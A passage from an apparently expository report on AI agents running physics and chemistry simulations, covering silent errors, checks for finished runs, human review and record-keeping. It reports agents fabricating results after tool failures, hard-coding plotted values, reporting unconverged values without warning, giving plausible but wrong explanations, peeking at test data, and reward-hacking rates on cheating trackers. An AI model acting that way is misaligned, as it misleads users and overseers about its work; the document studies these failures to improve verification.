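Park and colleagues then gave Paimon a whole study, to find the diffusion coefficient of lithium ions in one of three battery solvents. The work has five stages:

1. Mix the right numbers of molecules in a box and relax the structure.
2. Equilibrate the mixture with hydrogen atoms given the mass of tritium. Heavier atoms vibrate more slowly, which allows a time step of 2 femtoseconds.
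3. Restore the normal mass and equilibrate again with a step of 1 femtosecond.
4. Pick the moment at which the density is closest to its average, and start the main run at fixed volume from there.
5. Calculate the diffusion coefficient from the main run.

One such study takes about twelve hours on a graphics processor. To test hundreds of attempts, the researchers ran the simulations beforehand, put a check at each stage, and gave agents the saved output when they passed. The simplest version of the system completed all five stages in 29.7% of 300 attempts. Three additions raised the success rate to 74.7%. Letting the models reason more raised it to 90.0%, though that figure comes from 100 attempts with only one of the solvents.

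One addition was a standard file format in which each agent describes the data it passes on. Without it, the agent that analysed the density had to guess the layout of LAMMPS's log file, and it sometimes guessed wrong and so chose the wrong moment to start the main run. The format eliminated these errors and raised the fourth stage's pass rate by 29.9 percentage points.

The critic helped most in the last stage, where it raised the pass rate by 14.8 percentage points. It also reduced the errors that a user would be least likely to notice, which were wrong diffusion coefficients within a factor of two of the correct value. These fell from 17.8% to 7.5% of the attempts that reached the last stage.

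The remaining addition, a record of an earlier successful study, contributed 6.4 points. The records came from the same procedure with a different solvent, so the gain would probably be smaller for a new kind of study.

### How stage success rates multiply

The success rates of the stages multiply, as in the three-stage calculations of the previous section, so a 90.0% success rate over five stages requires an average of about 98% per stage. If later stages were just as hard, longer studies would go as follows:

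| Success over 5 stages | Average per stage | Over 10 stages | Over 20 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29.7% | 78% | 9% | under 1% |
| 74.7% | 94% | 56% | 31% |
| 90.0% | 98% | 81% | 66% |

An agent would have to get each stage right 99.5% of the time to get all 20 stages of a study right 90% of the time. An agent that does well on short studies may therefore still fail often on long ones, and a better model only increases the length at which failures become common.

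Tests between stages can raise the overall success rate. For the middle row, suppose a test after each stage catches half of the errors and the agent corrects them. The success rate per stage rises from 94.3% to 97.2%, and the success rate over 20 stages rises from 31% to 56%. A test that catches only half of the errors may therefore still be worth running, provided it comes before the next stage builds on the result.

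### Thirty complete studies

Park and colleagues also ran 30 studies with every simulation carried out in full. These studies used the shared file format, the critic and the higher level of reasoning, but no record of earlier successes. Twenty-two had no errors, 4 had benign errors and 4 had silent errors. None failed visibly, so the wrong results looked like correct ones. With so few runs, the true rate of silent errors could be anywhere from about 5 to 30%.

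In four of the eight flawed studies, the agent didn't follow a rule it had been given. To find the diffusion coefficient, the agent fits a straight line to the mean squared displacement over time. It was instructed to extend the simulation by a nanosecond if R², a measure of how well the line fits, was below 0.97. R² was slightly below this threshold in seven studies. The agent extended the simulation in three of them. In another three, it reported the unconverged value with a warning and advised a longer run, which the researchers counted as a benign error. In the last, it reported the value without a warning, so a user could not have known that anything was missing. The user had requested a "quick" simulation, and the agent cited this word, so the wording may have weakened the rule.

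A single GPT-5 agent also did the same 30 studies alone, with all the instructions and tools. It completed 17 correctly, visibly failed in one and made silent errors in 12, compared with 4 for the group of agents. Chance would produce a gap that large in only about 4% of such comparisons. However, the single agent used 55% as many GPT-5 output tokens, and Park and colleagues caution that they had not optimized it. The result supports dividing the work and reviewing each part, but does not show that several agents are always better than one. Both sets of studies concern one property of one kind of liquid.

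### A graphene reactor built by a beginner

Paimon followed a procedure that experts had written, but *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes a user new to the subject. A researcher with a background in electrical engineering and no training in fluid mechanics used language models to simulate a furnace that grows graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Methane flows with hydrogen and argon through a hot tube and breaks down on a copper foil, leaving its carbon there. The researcher used MOOSE, a free program for simulating physical processes that affect one another.

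The researcher used GPT-5.4 (later replaced by GPT-5.5) in Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. When asked for the complete simulation in one request, neither model ever produced one that converged. The researcher then split the work into six stages: temperature, methane transport, gas flow, the effect of heat on the flow, transport in a gas of varying density, and the reaction on the copper. Each model went through the stages twice, once with only the reactor's geometry and operating conditions, and once with four additional rules from published research.

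#### The wrong transport equation

Without the added rules, both models used the wrong equation for methane. If Y is the fraction of methane in the gas by mass, ρ the density of the gas, u its velocity and D the diffusion coefficient, the correct equation is

∂(ρY)/∂t + ∇·(ρuY) = ∇·(ρD∇Y).

The models wrote ∇·(uY) instead of ∇·(ρuY), which makes no difference at constant density. But in this furnace, the gas warms from 300 to 1,273 kelvin, so its density falls to about a quarter of its initial value and it speeds up. In steady flow, ∇·(ρu) is zero, so the correct equation keeps a uniform mixture uniform. The wrong term leaves an extra Y∇·u. With ∇·u at about 100 per second, this removes methane from the hot zone even though nothing is reacting.

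The simulation converged and showed methane dipping slightly around the copper, where a reaction would consume it, but the dip was an artefact. When the flow term was effectively removed to suppress the artefact, methane in the hot zone fell to 27% of its inlet level, which also looked like the result of a reaction.

#### Three revisions, one excuse

Claude made its most persistent errors with the added rules in place. The simulation tracks the coverage θ, the share of the copper that graphene already covers. New carbon can settle only on bare copper, so the deposition rate must include a factor that falls to zero as θ approaches 1, the simplest being 1 − θ. Claude's first version left this factor out, although self-limiting growth had come up repeatedly in the conversation. It also left out the hydrogen that etches graphene. A later version used a fixed methane level instead of the local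 one, and the next inverted the formula for gas density. In that version, graphene covered 98.5% of the copper within half a second, about 200 times too fast by Chiang and He's estimate.

Each time, Claude explained the result using the Damköhler number, which compares how fast a reaction runs with how fast the gas supplies material. The argument was coherent, but further questioning only added detail and did not correct the errors. The researcher found them only by checking the equations and code by hand.

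A short calculation would have ruled out the last version. The time to cover the surface is roughly the number of sites per unit area divided by the deposition rate per unit area. The paper's own rates give times from about 90 seconds to half an hour. The estimate is crude, but even the shortest of these times is about 180 times as long as half a second.

When GPT's simulation consumed no methane, GPT also attributed this to the Damköhler number, but the cause was an error in the density formula.

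#### A velocity four times too high

In the run without added rules, GPT set the speed of the gas at the inlet to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45. The gas flow was 100.5 cubic centimetres per minute, measured at the standard conditions of 273 kelvin and one atmosphere. In the tube, the gas is at 300 kelvin and 106.6 pascals, so it takes up far more room:

flow in the tube = 1.675 × 10⁻⁶ m³/s × (101,325/106.6) × (300/273) = 1.75 × 10⁻³ m³/s.

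Dividing by the tube's cross-sectional area, 5.07 × 10⁻⁴ square metres, gives 3.45 metres per second. The same calculation with the furnace temperature of 1,273 kelvin gives 14.6 metres per second, so GPT probably used the wrong temperature, although Chiang and He do not name a cause.

The stage's test was whether gas in the middle of the tube moved twice as fast as gas at the inlet. This ratio is the same at any speed, so the wrong value passed. It remained for 13 more prompts by Chiang and He's count, though their figures for the individual stages suggest more than 20.

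#### What the added rules changed

With the rules, GPT needed 2 prompts for the last stage instead of 23, and Claude needed 4 instead of 11. Over all six stages, GPT's total fell from 36 to 9 and Claude's from 16 to 10. The models followed published constraints more reliably when these were written as instructions (for example, that the transport term must contain the density) than when they were given as background information. Claude left out the role of hydrogen in etching, which was in its summary of the literature but not in its instructions.

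With the rules, every input file also converged on its first run, compared with about 52% for GPT and 85% for Claude without them. Yet these files include the ones with Claude's coverage errors. The rules prevented several wrong choices of equation, but neither model reliably implemented the right one.

All of this evidence comes from one operator working with one reactor. The same person built the reactor model under all four conditions and classified the failures, and may have learned from one condition to the next. GPT changed version partway through, and both companies have since released stronger models. The case shows that these errors can happen and how they go unnoticed, but it can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

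### Tests for a finished run

The errors in the two studies have different causes, but a simple test would have caught most of them. The table also lists a test that would not have helped.

| Silent error | Test that would have caught it | Test that it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Time step of 3 instead of 2 femtoseconds | repeat with half the time step | the run finishes |
| Displacement relative to the lithium ions | recalculate from the saved positions | repeated scripts agree |
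| Missing `virial` option | compare the script with the formula, or use a second method | syntax check |
| Wrong starting moment for the main run | compare its density with the average | the run finishes |
| Diffusion coefficient from too short a run | compare R² with the required minimum | plausible value |
| Methane equation without the density | run without the reaction | the solver converges |
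| Missing limit on graphene growth | set the coverage to 1 | coverage stays between 0 and 1 |
| Coverage 200 times too fast | estimate the time by hand | mass balance |
| Inlet velocity of 14.6 metres per second | calculate it from the gas flow | ratio of the velocities |

**Hand calculations.** Anyone who can find the flow rate and tube size can check the inlet velocity by hand in a few minutes. An equally quick check of the simulated system's dimensions would have exposed the oversized niobium box in the Purdue test. The person checking should start from the original request, because a value copied from the agent's report may already contain the error.

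**Conservation balances.** Mass that enters a reactor has to leave it, react or accumulate. One attempt to repair the methane equation created a mass error of 4.4%, which a balance reveals immediately. In molecular dynamics, the total energy should stay constant once the temperature and pressure controls are off, so strong swings or a steady drift point to a time step that is too long. If the controls are on, they can hide the problem by removing the excess heat. A good balance does not prove that the rates are right. Claude's graphene simulation conserved mass almost to the limit of the computer's precision, but the copper filled up far too fast.

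Running a simulation with the effect under study switched off can reveal wrong results. Without a reaction, the methane level should be the same at both ends of the tube. Chiang and He recommend rejecting the model if the levels differ by more than 0.01%, whatever explanation the assistant offers. After the correction, the difference was below that threshold. Similar checks apply to other simulations. A material at uniform temperature should carry no net heat when averaged over time, and a liquid at rest should not drift.

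Some wrong results can be caught by checking them against known limits. Deposition has to stop at full coverage, so setting θ to 1 and checking that the deposition rate is zero would have exposed the factor Claude left out in one step. A similar test could have caught the wrong copper vacancy energies that seven of Mohanty and colleagues' scripts reported, because the sign of that energy is known in advance.

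It also helps to change an input that should affect the result and check that the result changes. In one version of the graphene model, the code used a fixed methane level, so the coverage was the same everywhere on the copper. Moving the copper or halving the methane in the gas phase would not have changed the coverage. The researcher found GPT's density error in a similar way, by running the model with an artificially thick piece of copper.

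**Convergence.** A solver converges when it has solved the equations it was given, even if they are the wrong ones. This is different from convergence of the result, which means that a finer grid, a shorter time step or a longer run no longer changes the answer noticeably. For the common integration methods, the error from the time step is proportional to the square of the step. If halving the step changes a result by δ, the first run's error was about 4δ/3, provided the step is small enough for this rule to hold and random scatter is smaller than δ.

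**Repeated runs.** Starting the same simulation from different random velocities shows how much the answer varies by chance. If n independent runs have a standard deviation s, the uncertainty of their average is about s/√n. Having the agent redo its work exposes occasional mistakes, such as a misread log file, but not mistakes it makes nearly every time, like the one with the `com` option. Catching those requires a second calculation that uses a different method. For example, someone can compute the displacement from the saved positions with another program, or find a thermal conductivity by heating one end of the sample and cooling the other.

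**The user should write down the expected value and the tolerance before each stage begins.** Once a plausible result appears, it is easy to find reasons to accept it, and the assistant will supply more. The wrong inlet velocity passed because the test checked only a ratio, so at least one criterion per stage should check an absolute value. For the diffusion coefficient, the instructions set a threshold and told the agent to extend the run if the fit missed it, but they did not say how to report a value that still fell short, and one such value reached the user without a warning. Each criterion should therefore include a rule for reporting a miss, and the user should compare the result with the threshold directly.

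The reference value can also be wrong. Chiang and He expected the flow in the middle of the tube to be twice as fast as at the inlet, which is right for a round tube. But they describe their model as a flat two-dimensional slice, for which the factor is 1.5.

These tests were matched to the errors after the errors were known. Neither study measured how many unknown errors such tests would find, or how often they would reject a sound result. But the tests take little work compared with the simulations. The run without a reaction uses the same file with one process removed, and most of the other tests take a few lines of arithmetic.

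### Results that no simulation produced

All these tests are reliable only if the agent ran the simulation and reported its actual output. Some agents invent answers instead, as MDGYM showed, and an invented number can pass a physical test because the agent can roughly predict the right answer without running the simulation.

*PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents reproduce published physics papers, describes an agent that had to simulate a quantum system. The required method sweeps back and forth along a chain of particles, improving the solution each time. The agent's program had all the expected parts, but the sweeping stage only repeated the warm-up. The scripts that drew the figures plotted exponential curves with constants written into the code instead of the simulation's results. The files had the right format, but the values in several of the main figures were wrong by orders of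 magnitude. Such fabrication typically began after the agent ran into errors, convergence problems or slow code.

Whether an agent reports a tool's failure depends partly on how the tool fails. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes an experiment with 30 tasks in which researchers planted nine kinds of fault in an agent's tools. When a tool refused outright, agents tended to report the failure honestly. When it returned incomplete data, they fabricated answers in up to 38% of cases, usually because they had accepted the data without noticing the problem. A simulation that stops early and leaves a half-written output file also gives the agent incomplete data.

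In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed stated a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on their instructions. Adding one sentence that gave the agent a standard way to report a failure cut that rate roughly tenfold. Agents that were told plainly that the tool had failed reported the failure honestly. A program that runs simulations for an agent should therefore check that the job reached its last step and that the output is complete, and return an explicit failure if either check fails.

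To detect fabrication, someone has to trace the reported number back to the run. The scheduler's records show whether the job ran and for how long, and a separate script can recalculate the number from the raw output. The output should also fluctuate as real output does. In the aluminium example, the temperature of 500 atoms at 300 kelvin fluctuates by about 11 kelvin, so a log with a nearly constant temperature would be suspect. An agent could also invent realistic noise, so the scheduler's records, kept where the agent cannot edit them, are better evidence.

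An agent can also run real calculations and still game the result, for example by exploiting a weakness in the test it has to pass. This is usually called reward hacking, and current models differ widely in how often they do it. The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of such behaviour on 1 December 2026. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate over 25 scenarios, at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%. At the high end, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash had passed 89% of the single tasks in CompMat-Bench, so a capable model may still cheat often.

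The rates also depend on the test. *CheatBench*, from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, covers ten categories of task, including mathematical research and coding. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest in that test, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok. Opus 5.5 cheated nearly three times as often as in Gray Swan's scenarios. Neither test measures cheating in chemistry simulation specifically, and *CheatBench* (2026) cautions that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the planted opportunities to cheat.

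Both tests are more useful for choosing between models than for predicting how often an agent will cheat in a given project. Even a low rate adds up over many chances. If an agent cheated on 4.1% of its chances, independently each time, it would have an 88% probability of cheating at least once in 50 chances. At 0.8%, the probability would still be 33%.

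## Human review of inputs and results

Software can run most of the tests in the previous section, but a person has to choose them, set their limits and decide what happens when a run fails one. Several of the groups above also want an expert to inspect inputs and results directly. This review only works if the expert can change or block an input before the run starts, or reject a result before anyone uses it.

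### An argument with a missing premise

The case for human review usually rests on three premises:

- Silent errors give no signal, because the run finishes normally.
- Language models share blind spots, so a second model may miss the same error.
- Someone has to answer for the result, and a language model cannot.

These do not yet show that a person should do the reviewing. That conclusion also requires people to be reasonably good at finding the errors, and this unstated premise is the weakest part of the argument.

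Many of the silent errors described above were silent only because nobody had written a test for them. Once someone writes a test for imaginary frequencies, for example, software can apply it equally reliably to every run. People are needed mainly to catch errors that no test covers, especially omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. Individual systems caught between 30 and 71 of the errors, and together they caught 93. Litvak had created all seven of the remaining errors by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. A DFT input that is missing its van der Waals correction has the same kind of error, and a reviewer has to know that the line should be there to catch it.

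There is good evidence that models share blind spots. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At an error rate of 8%, when one model is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92). Three such judges provide about as much evidence as 1.4 judges whose errors are independent.

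The overlap is far from complete, though, as Litvak's pooled result shows. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in code and documents. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A second model is worth running, but its approval is weak evidence that an input is right.

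Some mistakes are visible only to someone who knows a field's conventions. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers looked for bugs of this kind, such as code that interpolates interest rates linearly when the convention is log-linear. Their detection rate ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. A specialist is especially useful for catching these mistakes, and can write the convention down so that software checks it next time.

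The premise about responsibility is a moral and practical claim, so no experiment can settle it. Dral and colleagues used agents to build their survey database and draft their article, and they take full responsibility for the content. They had every reference checked, which revealed wrong author lists, an identifier that led to an unrelated paper, and descriptions that did not match the cited work. Someone can answer for a result without reading every input, as the head of a laboratory does for students' work, but they need real control. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a human check can be ineffective because the reviewer sees too little, arrives too late, has no practical way to check the work, or has no authority to stop it.

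### How often people notice errors

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to reviewing a simulation, in *DiscoveryAgent*. Their agent had carried out a long computational study of how mutations affect proteins. They generated a paper about the study and inserted errors that misrepresented the code or the logs. Eight people each had an hour to find the errors. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the full record of the agent's work and an audit agent, a language model that searches the record and answers questions about it.

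| Result | Paper and code only | With record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

People who had only the paper and the code found almost nothing, even though they knew there were errors. The study is small, and it does not separate the effect of the record from the effect of the audit agent. The inserted errors also suited the method, because each one contradicted something in the code or the logs, and an audit agent can search for contradictions. If an agent chooses the wrong boundary condition for a simulation and reports it faithfully, there is no contradiction to find.

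In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. If reviewing simulations is similar, a reviewer is more likely to notice a projectile that is 100 times too fast than a diffusion coefficient that is 10% too low. Experts who noticed an error rarely changed their own ratings afterwards.

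People may also give up a correct judgement because an AI system disagrees. Accepting incorrect AI output is called overreliance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians questions about skin diseases. Each physician answered alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 correct ones.

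When the AI was wrong, physicians who had been right were much more likely to keep their answer if they thought that none of the sources supported the AI. They kept it in 23 of 25 such cases, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought that at least one source did. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so the questions may have differed in other ways. But a similar thing happened in the graphene study, where a coherent argument about the Damköhler number made wrong results look right.

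Overreliance is sometimes less common than this. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists lost accuracy after AI assistance in 0.6% of observations, compared with 3.1% (23 of 736) for Chanda and colleagues' physicians. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that overreliance seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

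None of these studies tested people on simulation inputs. A simulation reviewer usually has more time than a physician answering a multiple-choice question, and can rerun a calculation or work out a number by hand. But an input file contains many interacting settings, and their effects may appear only after hours of computing. The 44% is therefore a reason for caution, but it can't be used as an estimate for simulation. Experts also make mistakes in their own simulations. In MDGYM, they missed eight of 95 quantities.

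### An engineer played by a language model

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) seems to provide a count of review decisions during simulations, which those studies lack. Its harness is for finite element analysis, which divides an object into small elements to calculate, for example, how it deforms under load. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 operates Abaqus, a widely used program for this analysis. An engineer confirms the problem description, approves the plan, and later answers questions when the agent is uncertain or stuck.

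Without early questions, a language model may assume inputs that the user never gave. When asked only for a model of a cube under compression, one wrote 193 lines of code for a steel cube with 10-millimetre edges, although the request mentioned neither steel nor a size. MarkovSim's agent first asked about the size, material, load and supports.

Lei and colleagues ran six benchmark problems three times each, and 16 of the 18 runs came within 10% of the reference value. The runs contained 134 review points, about seven per run. The reviewer approved the work at 79.9% of them and made 27 corrections. All 27 concerned engineering intent, such as the direction of a load or the shape shown in a drawing, rather than the software.

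However, the "proxy engineer" was an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model than the one it reviewed, and no human engineer took part. A supervising agent, also running on Opus 4.8, checked each of the proxy's decisions before passing it on and graded the results. The proxy had access to the problem, the model, the scripts, the result files and rendered images, but not the reference values. Lei and colleagues chose this arrangement because a human expert might know the published answer and could not review the same problem three times independently.

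The 79.9% therefore doesn't measure how often a person would approve such work, or how often a person would be right. The proxy also started fresh at every review point, so it could not get tired or get used to approving, which are two of the main worries about human reviewers. Even the split between intent and software may come from the design, because the paper describes the proxy as replying with either an approval or a correction of intent, so it may never have been able to correct the software. Without a comparison that leaves out the reviewer, nobody can tell how many of the 27 corrections kept a run from failing. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test the system with practising engineers.

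The two failed runs are more useful evidence. In one, on a heated membrane, the agent reported a stress of the right size but the wrong sign, confusing tension with compression. The error passed the agent's checks and the proxy's review, but an engineer who had written down which of the two to expect could have caught it immediately. In the other, two steps used mismatched units. This was discovered only at the end, and the attempted repair damaged the model.

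Across all 18 runs, eight faults passed the checks of the step where they arose. Two of these were conflicts between steps that were each sound on their own. Someone who approves a model step by step should therefore also inspect the finished model as a whole.

### Approving one run or a whole campaign

ChatAtom, the molecular dynamics agent by Mohanty and colleagues, asks the actual user its questions. The user has to approve both the plan and the script before the script runs. If the user edits the script, ChatAtom runs the edited version. For a job on a cluster, ChatAtom also shows the user the file that requests computing time, and it transfers nothing until the user agrees.

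This gives the user control, but someone who cannot write a LAMMPS script may not be able to judge one. The agent's own report is not a dependable safeguard either, since it explained the unrealistic strength of the simulated aluminium but gave no warning about the same problem with copper.

The user approves a campaign only once, by accepting the aim, the range of each parameter and a template script. The agent then chooses and runs the trials. In a test, the agent looked for the temperature, stretching rate and initial crack length at which a crack in copper grows least, and completed all 15 trials unattended. Every trial used the same template with different values, so reading all 15 scripts would have revealed little more than reading the first one carefully.

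The single approval does not cover the conclusions. The agent correctly predicted that the crack would not grow in the fifth trial, but misused a concept from fracture mechanics to explain why. In another trial, it attributed a 60 square ångström increase in the crack surface to small voids. Mohanty and colleagues point out that this is the area of a few surface atoms and may be a measurement error. The campaign stops after three failed trials in a row, but this rule does not catch silent errors because runs that contain them do not count as failed.

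### How much checking is worth the time

Reviewing an agent's work can use up much of the time the agent saves. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates that review time alone would limit GPT-5's speedup to 3.6 times on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, even if every output were correct.

Lijo also gives a simple rule for when checking pays. Suppose a fraction q of the runs is wrong, it takes κ minutes on average to find an error that is present, repairing it takes R minutes, and an error that gets through costs c minutes later. In the first minute of checking, the chance of finding an error is about q/κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes. Checking therefore pays if

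q > κ / (c − R).

Suppose κ is 20 minutes and R is 10 minutes. If a wrong run is one point among many and takes two hours to sort out later, checking each run individually saves time only if more than 18% of runs are wrong. If the run decides which material a laboratory spends 80 hours making, the threshold falls to 0.4%. An input file that needs no individual review in one project may therefore need a thorough review in another.

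In this model, a reviewer who follows the rule checks less as the agent improves, so the share of errors that get through stays the same until the agent is good enough to need no checking. Making errors easier to find lowers κ and with it the threshold, so fewer errors get through.

The rule works only if the reviewer has a realistic estimate of q. Lijo tested the effect of a wrong estimate on an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each of a series of financial briefs. When told that the author made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs, up from none. The experiment did not test people, but the same could happen to a person who has approved a hundred good runs and expects the next one to be good. None of the studies above followed human reviewers for that long.

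### What to read, and in what order

The evidence suggests an order that puts the reviewer's own judgement before the agent's explanation. No one has tested this particular procedure.

1. Read the original request and write down the expected result, including its sign and rough size.
2. Look for what is missing from the input, using the list of settings that a request should fix.
3. Check the physical model: the interatomic potential or DFT approximation, the boundaries, and what the run holds constant.
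4. Recalculate the numbers that set the scale, with their units. These include the dimensions, number of atoms, temperature, pressure, speeds and duration.
5. Compare the commands that measure the result with the formula for it.
6. Read every change since the last approved version, including repairs the agent made after a failed run.
7. After the run, look at the raw output and the results of the automatic tests, and only then at the agent's conclusions.

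In the aluminium file from the opening section, a reviewer would first check that `pair_coeff` names the requested potential. They would then multiply `timestep` by the number of steps, work out the size of the crystal from `lattice` and `region`, and check that the pressure in `fix` is in bar. Software can check most of the remaining lines.

Software should check everything that has a definite answer, including syntax, missing files, unit conversions, atom counts, convergence limits, mass and energy balances, and whether the job reached its last step. Mohanty and colleagues also suggest having the system compare the script with the approved plan and point out the choices that matter most, such as the shape of a defect. Reviewers then have more time to examine the boundaries because they don't have to look for errors such as misspelt keywords.

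Beginners can do part of the review, such as comparing dimensions, durations and signs with the request. The newcomer in the graphene study eventually found the errors. Someone who knows the method should approve the physical model and the commands that measure the result, at least for the first run.

A person should review every run if the agent writes a new script each time, or if each result leads to its own expensive or dangerous step. When many runs share an approved template, reviewing a sample is enough if software tests every run. The reviewer should choose the sample at random, because an agent that chooses it may pick the runs that went well.

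The campaign should stop if the reviewer finds a silent error in a run that passed every automatic test. Someone then has to find the cause, search all the runs for it, add a test and draw a new sample. The campaign should also pause when unreviewed results pile up. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that review capacity does not grow just because agents produce more work.

### Reviewer time for 1,000 runs

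Suppose an agent runs 1,000 simulations from one template, and a specialist needs two hours to review the plan and template and 20 minutes to review each run with its output. Reviewing everything would take about 335 hours, or more than eight working weeks. Now suppose the specialist reviews the first ten runs, the 50 that software tests flag among the other 990, and a random 60 of the remaining 940.

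| Part of the review | Runs | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and template | – | 2.0 |
| First runs | 10 | 3.3 |
| Runs flagged by software | 50 | 16.7 |
| Random sample of the rest | 60 | 20.0 |
| Runs on which the conclusion depends | 10 | 3.3 |
| Total | 130 | 45.3 |

The last group of runs matters because the aim of a campaign is often to find an extreme, such as the strongest or most stable material. An error can easily produce an extreme value, so the ten best results may contain more errors than ten chosen at random.

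If all 60 runs in the random sample are correct, the specialist can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the untested runs are wrong. (With n correct runs, the limit is about 3/n.) Roughly 45 of the 940 untested results could still be wrong. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 correct runs and 100 hours instead of 20.

These limits assume that the reviewer finds every error. If the reviewer finds only 44% of errors, as in EduPanel, the error rate could still be 11%, or about 100 wrong results, even when all 60 reviewed runs appear correct. Reviewing more runs does not help catch an error in the template, because someone who overlooks a wrong option in the first script will probably overlook it in the sixtieth. Having a second specialist spend an extra two hours checking the template is probably more useful than reviewing six more runs.

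The same arithmetic shows when to stop reviewing individual runs. Under Lijo's rule, the number of correct runs needed, all of the same kind, is about 3 divided by the threshold. That is about 15 runs for the 18% threshold and about 700 for the 0.4% threshold. The count should start again after a change to a new template or a new version of the language model, because the error rate may be different.

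### Records that make review possible

A person who sees only the final result often cannot tell where an error came from. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its visible output. The agent did not fully complete any task, because many different internal faults can produce the same output. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) cites a similar finding about AI systems that write research papers. Reviewers who read only the paper could easily overlook problems such as selectively chosen test data, and needed the logs and code to find them.

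Queen and colleagues measured how much their agent's record helps an AI auditor. They took 50 claims from a report by the agent, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the altered ones. The auditor's F1 score was 0.965 with the record and 0.268 without it. F1 combines the share of altered claims that were flagged with the share of flagged claims that were in fact altered, with a maximum of 1.

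Even with extensive logs, auditors can miss errors if the evidence is hard to find. Another research agent's report gave a dataset's coverage as 58.7%, when the true value was 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary pointed to another file for the true value instead of stating it. In a coding agent's record, all three auditors missed that the report had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence was scattered across separate experiments. The seven errors that no system caught in Litvak's test were also omissions.

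DiscoveryAgent saves the conversations, settings and intermediate results at each step, and keeps every version of the code. The audit agent has no tools for editing these files. Researchers can also use the saved steps to undo mistakes. When an audit showed that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data it was supposed to predict, the researchers went back to an earlier state, tightened the restrictions and repeated the later work.

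Failed attempts and human corrections also belong in the record. The AutoMat agent that tried several temperature ranges until it nearly matched the published accuracy would look much more convincing if the record kept only its last attempt. Without the corrections, a reader cannot tell what the agent achieved alone. MarkovSim stores each correction with the step it concerns and treats the correction as part of that step's specification from then on.

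The three points on which Dral and colleagues want to grade agents are a useful way to organize these records:

| Question | Records that help answer it |
|---|---|
| Was the procedure valid? | original request, prompts, approved plan and its revisions, complete input files |
| Did the computation run correctly? | versions of the language model and simulation program, job logs, raw output, failed attempts |
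| Do the conclusions follow from it? | analysis scripts, the output behind each claim, human corrections |

Dral and colleagues also propose a reporting standard for papers about such agents. Each paper should state the licence, the version of the language model, how much work the agent can take on, where people intervened, and whether users can try the system online. It should come with run traces, tests and code that runs as published. It should give the cost of the language model and the simulations for every run, including failed attempts.

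Current practice falls well short of this. Of the 61 systems in the survey, 34 state a licence. Dral and colleagues found none for the other 27, including seven whose code is public, so readers can study that code but may not reuse it. Most systems come without tests. Several cannot run as published because a module is missing, the command that starts the program is disabled, or the code refers to a folder on the author's own computer. Users can try only five online without installing anything, including the group's own Protomia, a hosted service that is not open source.

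A research group that uses one of these systems can still save its own prompts, input files, logs and raw output. Another group with the same simulation program and potential files can then repeat the simulation without the agent.

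## Simulations used as evidence in safety decisions

Other researchers can repeat a published simulation and correct its errors. But when a simulation helps to show that a medicine, an implant or a reactor part is safe, an error may injure people before anyone repeats the work. Regulators therefore want evidence in advance that the result is accurate enough for the particular decision, in a form that an outsider can inspect. A finished run with no known errors does not meet that standard, whether a person or an agent wrote the input file.

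### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that the computer solved the chosen equations correctly, and validation means checking that those equations, with the chosen settings, describe the real system.

Suppose an engineer simulates a tibial tray, the metal plate of a knee implant that sits on top of the shin bone, to find its highest stress. The program divides the tray into small elements and calculates 200 megapascals. With elements half the size it gives 212, and with elements half that size, 215. The second change is a quarter of the first. If this pattern continues, further halving would add about 1 in total (3/4 + 3/16 + ...), so the exact solution is close to 216. The finest run is within 0.5% of that, which is good verification.

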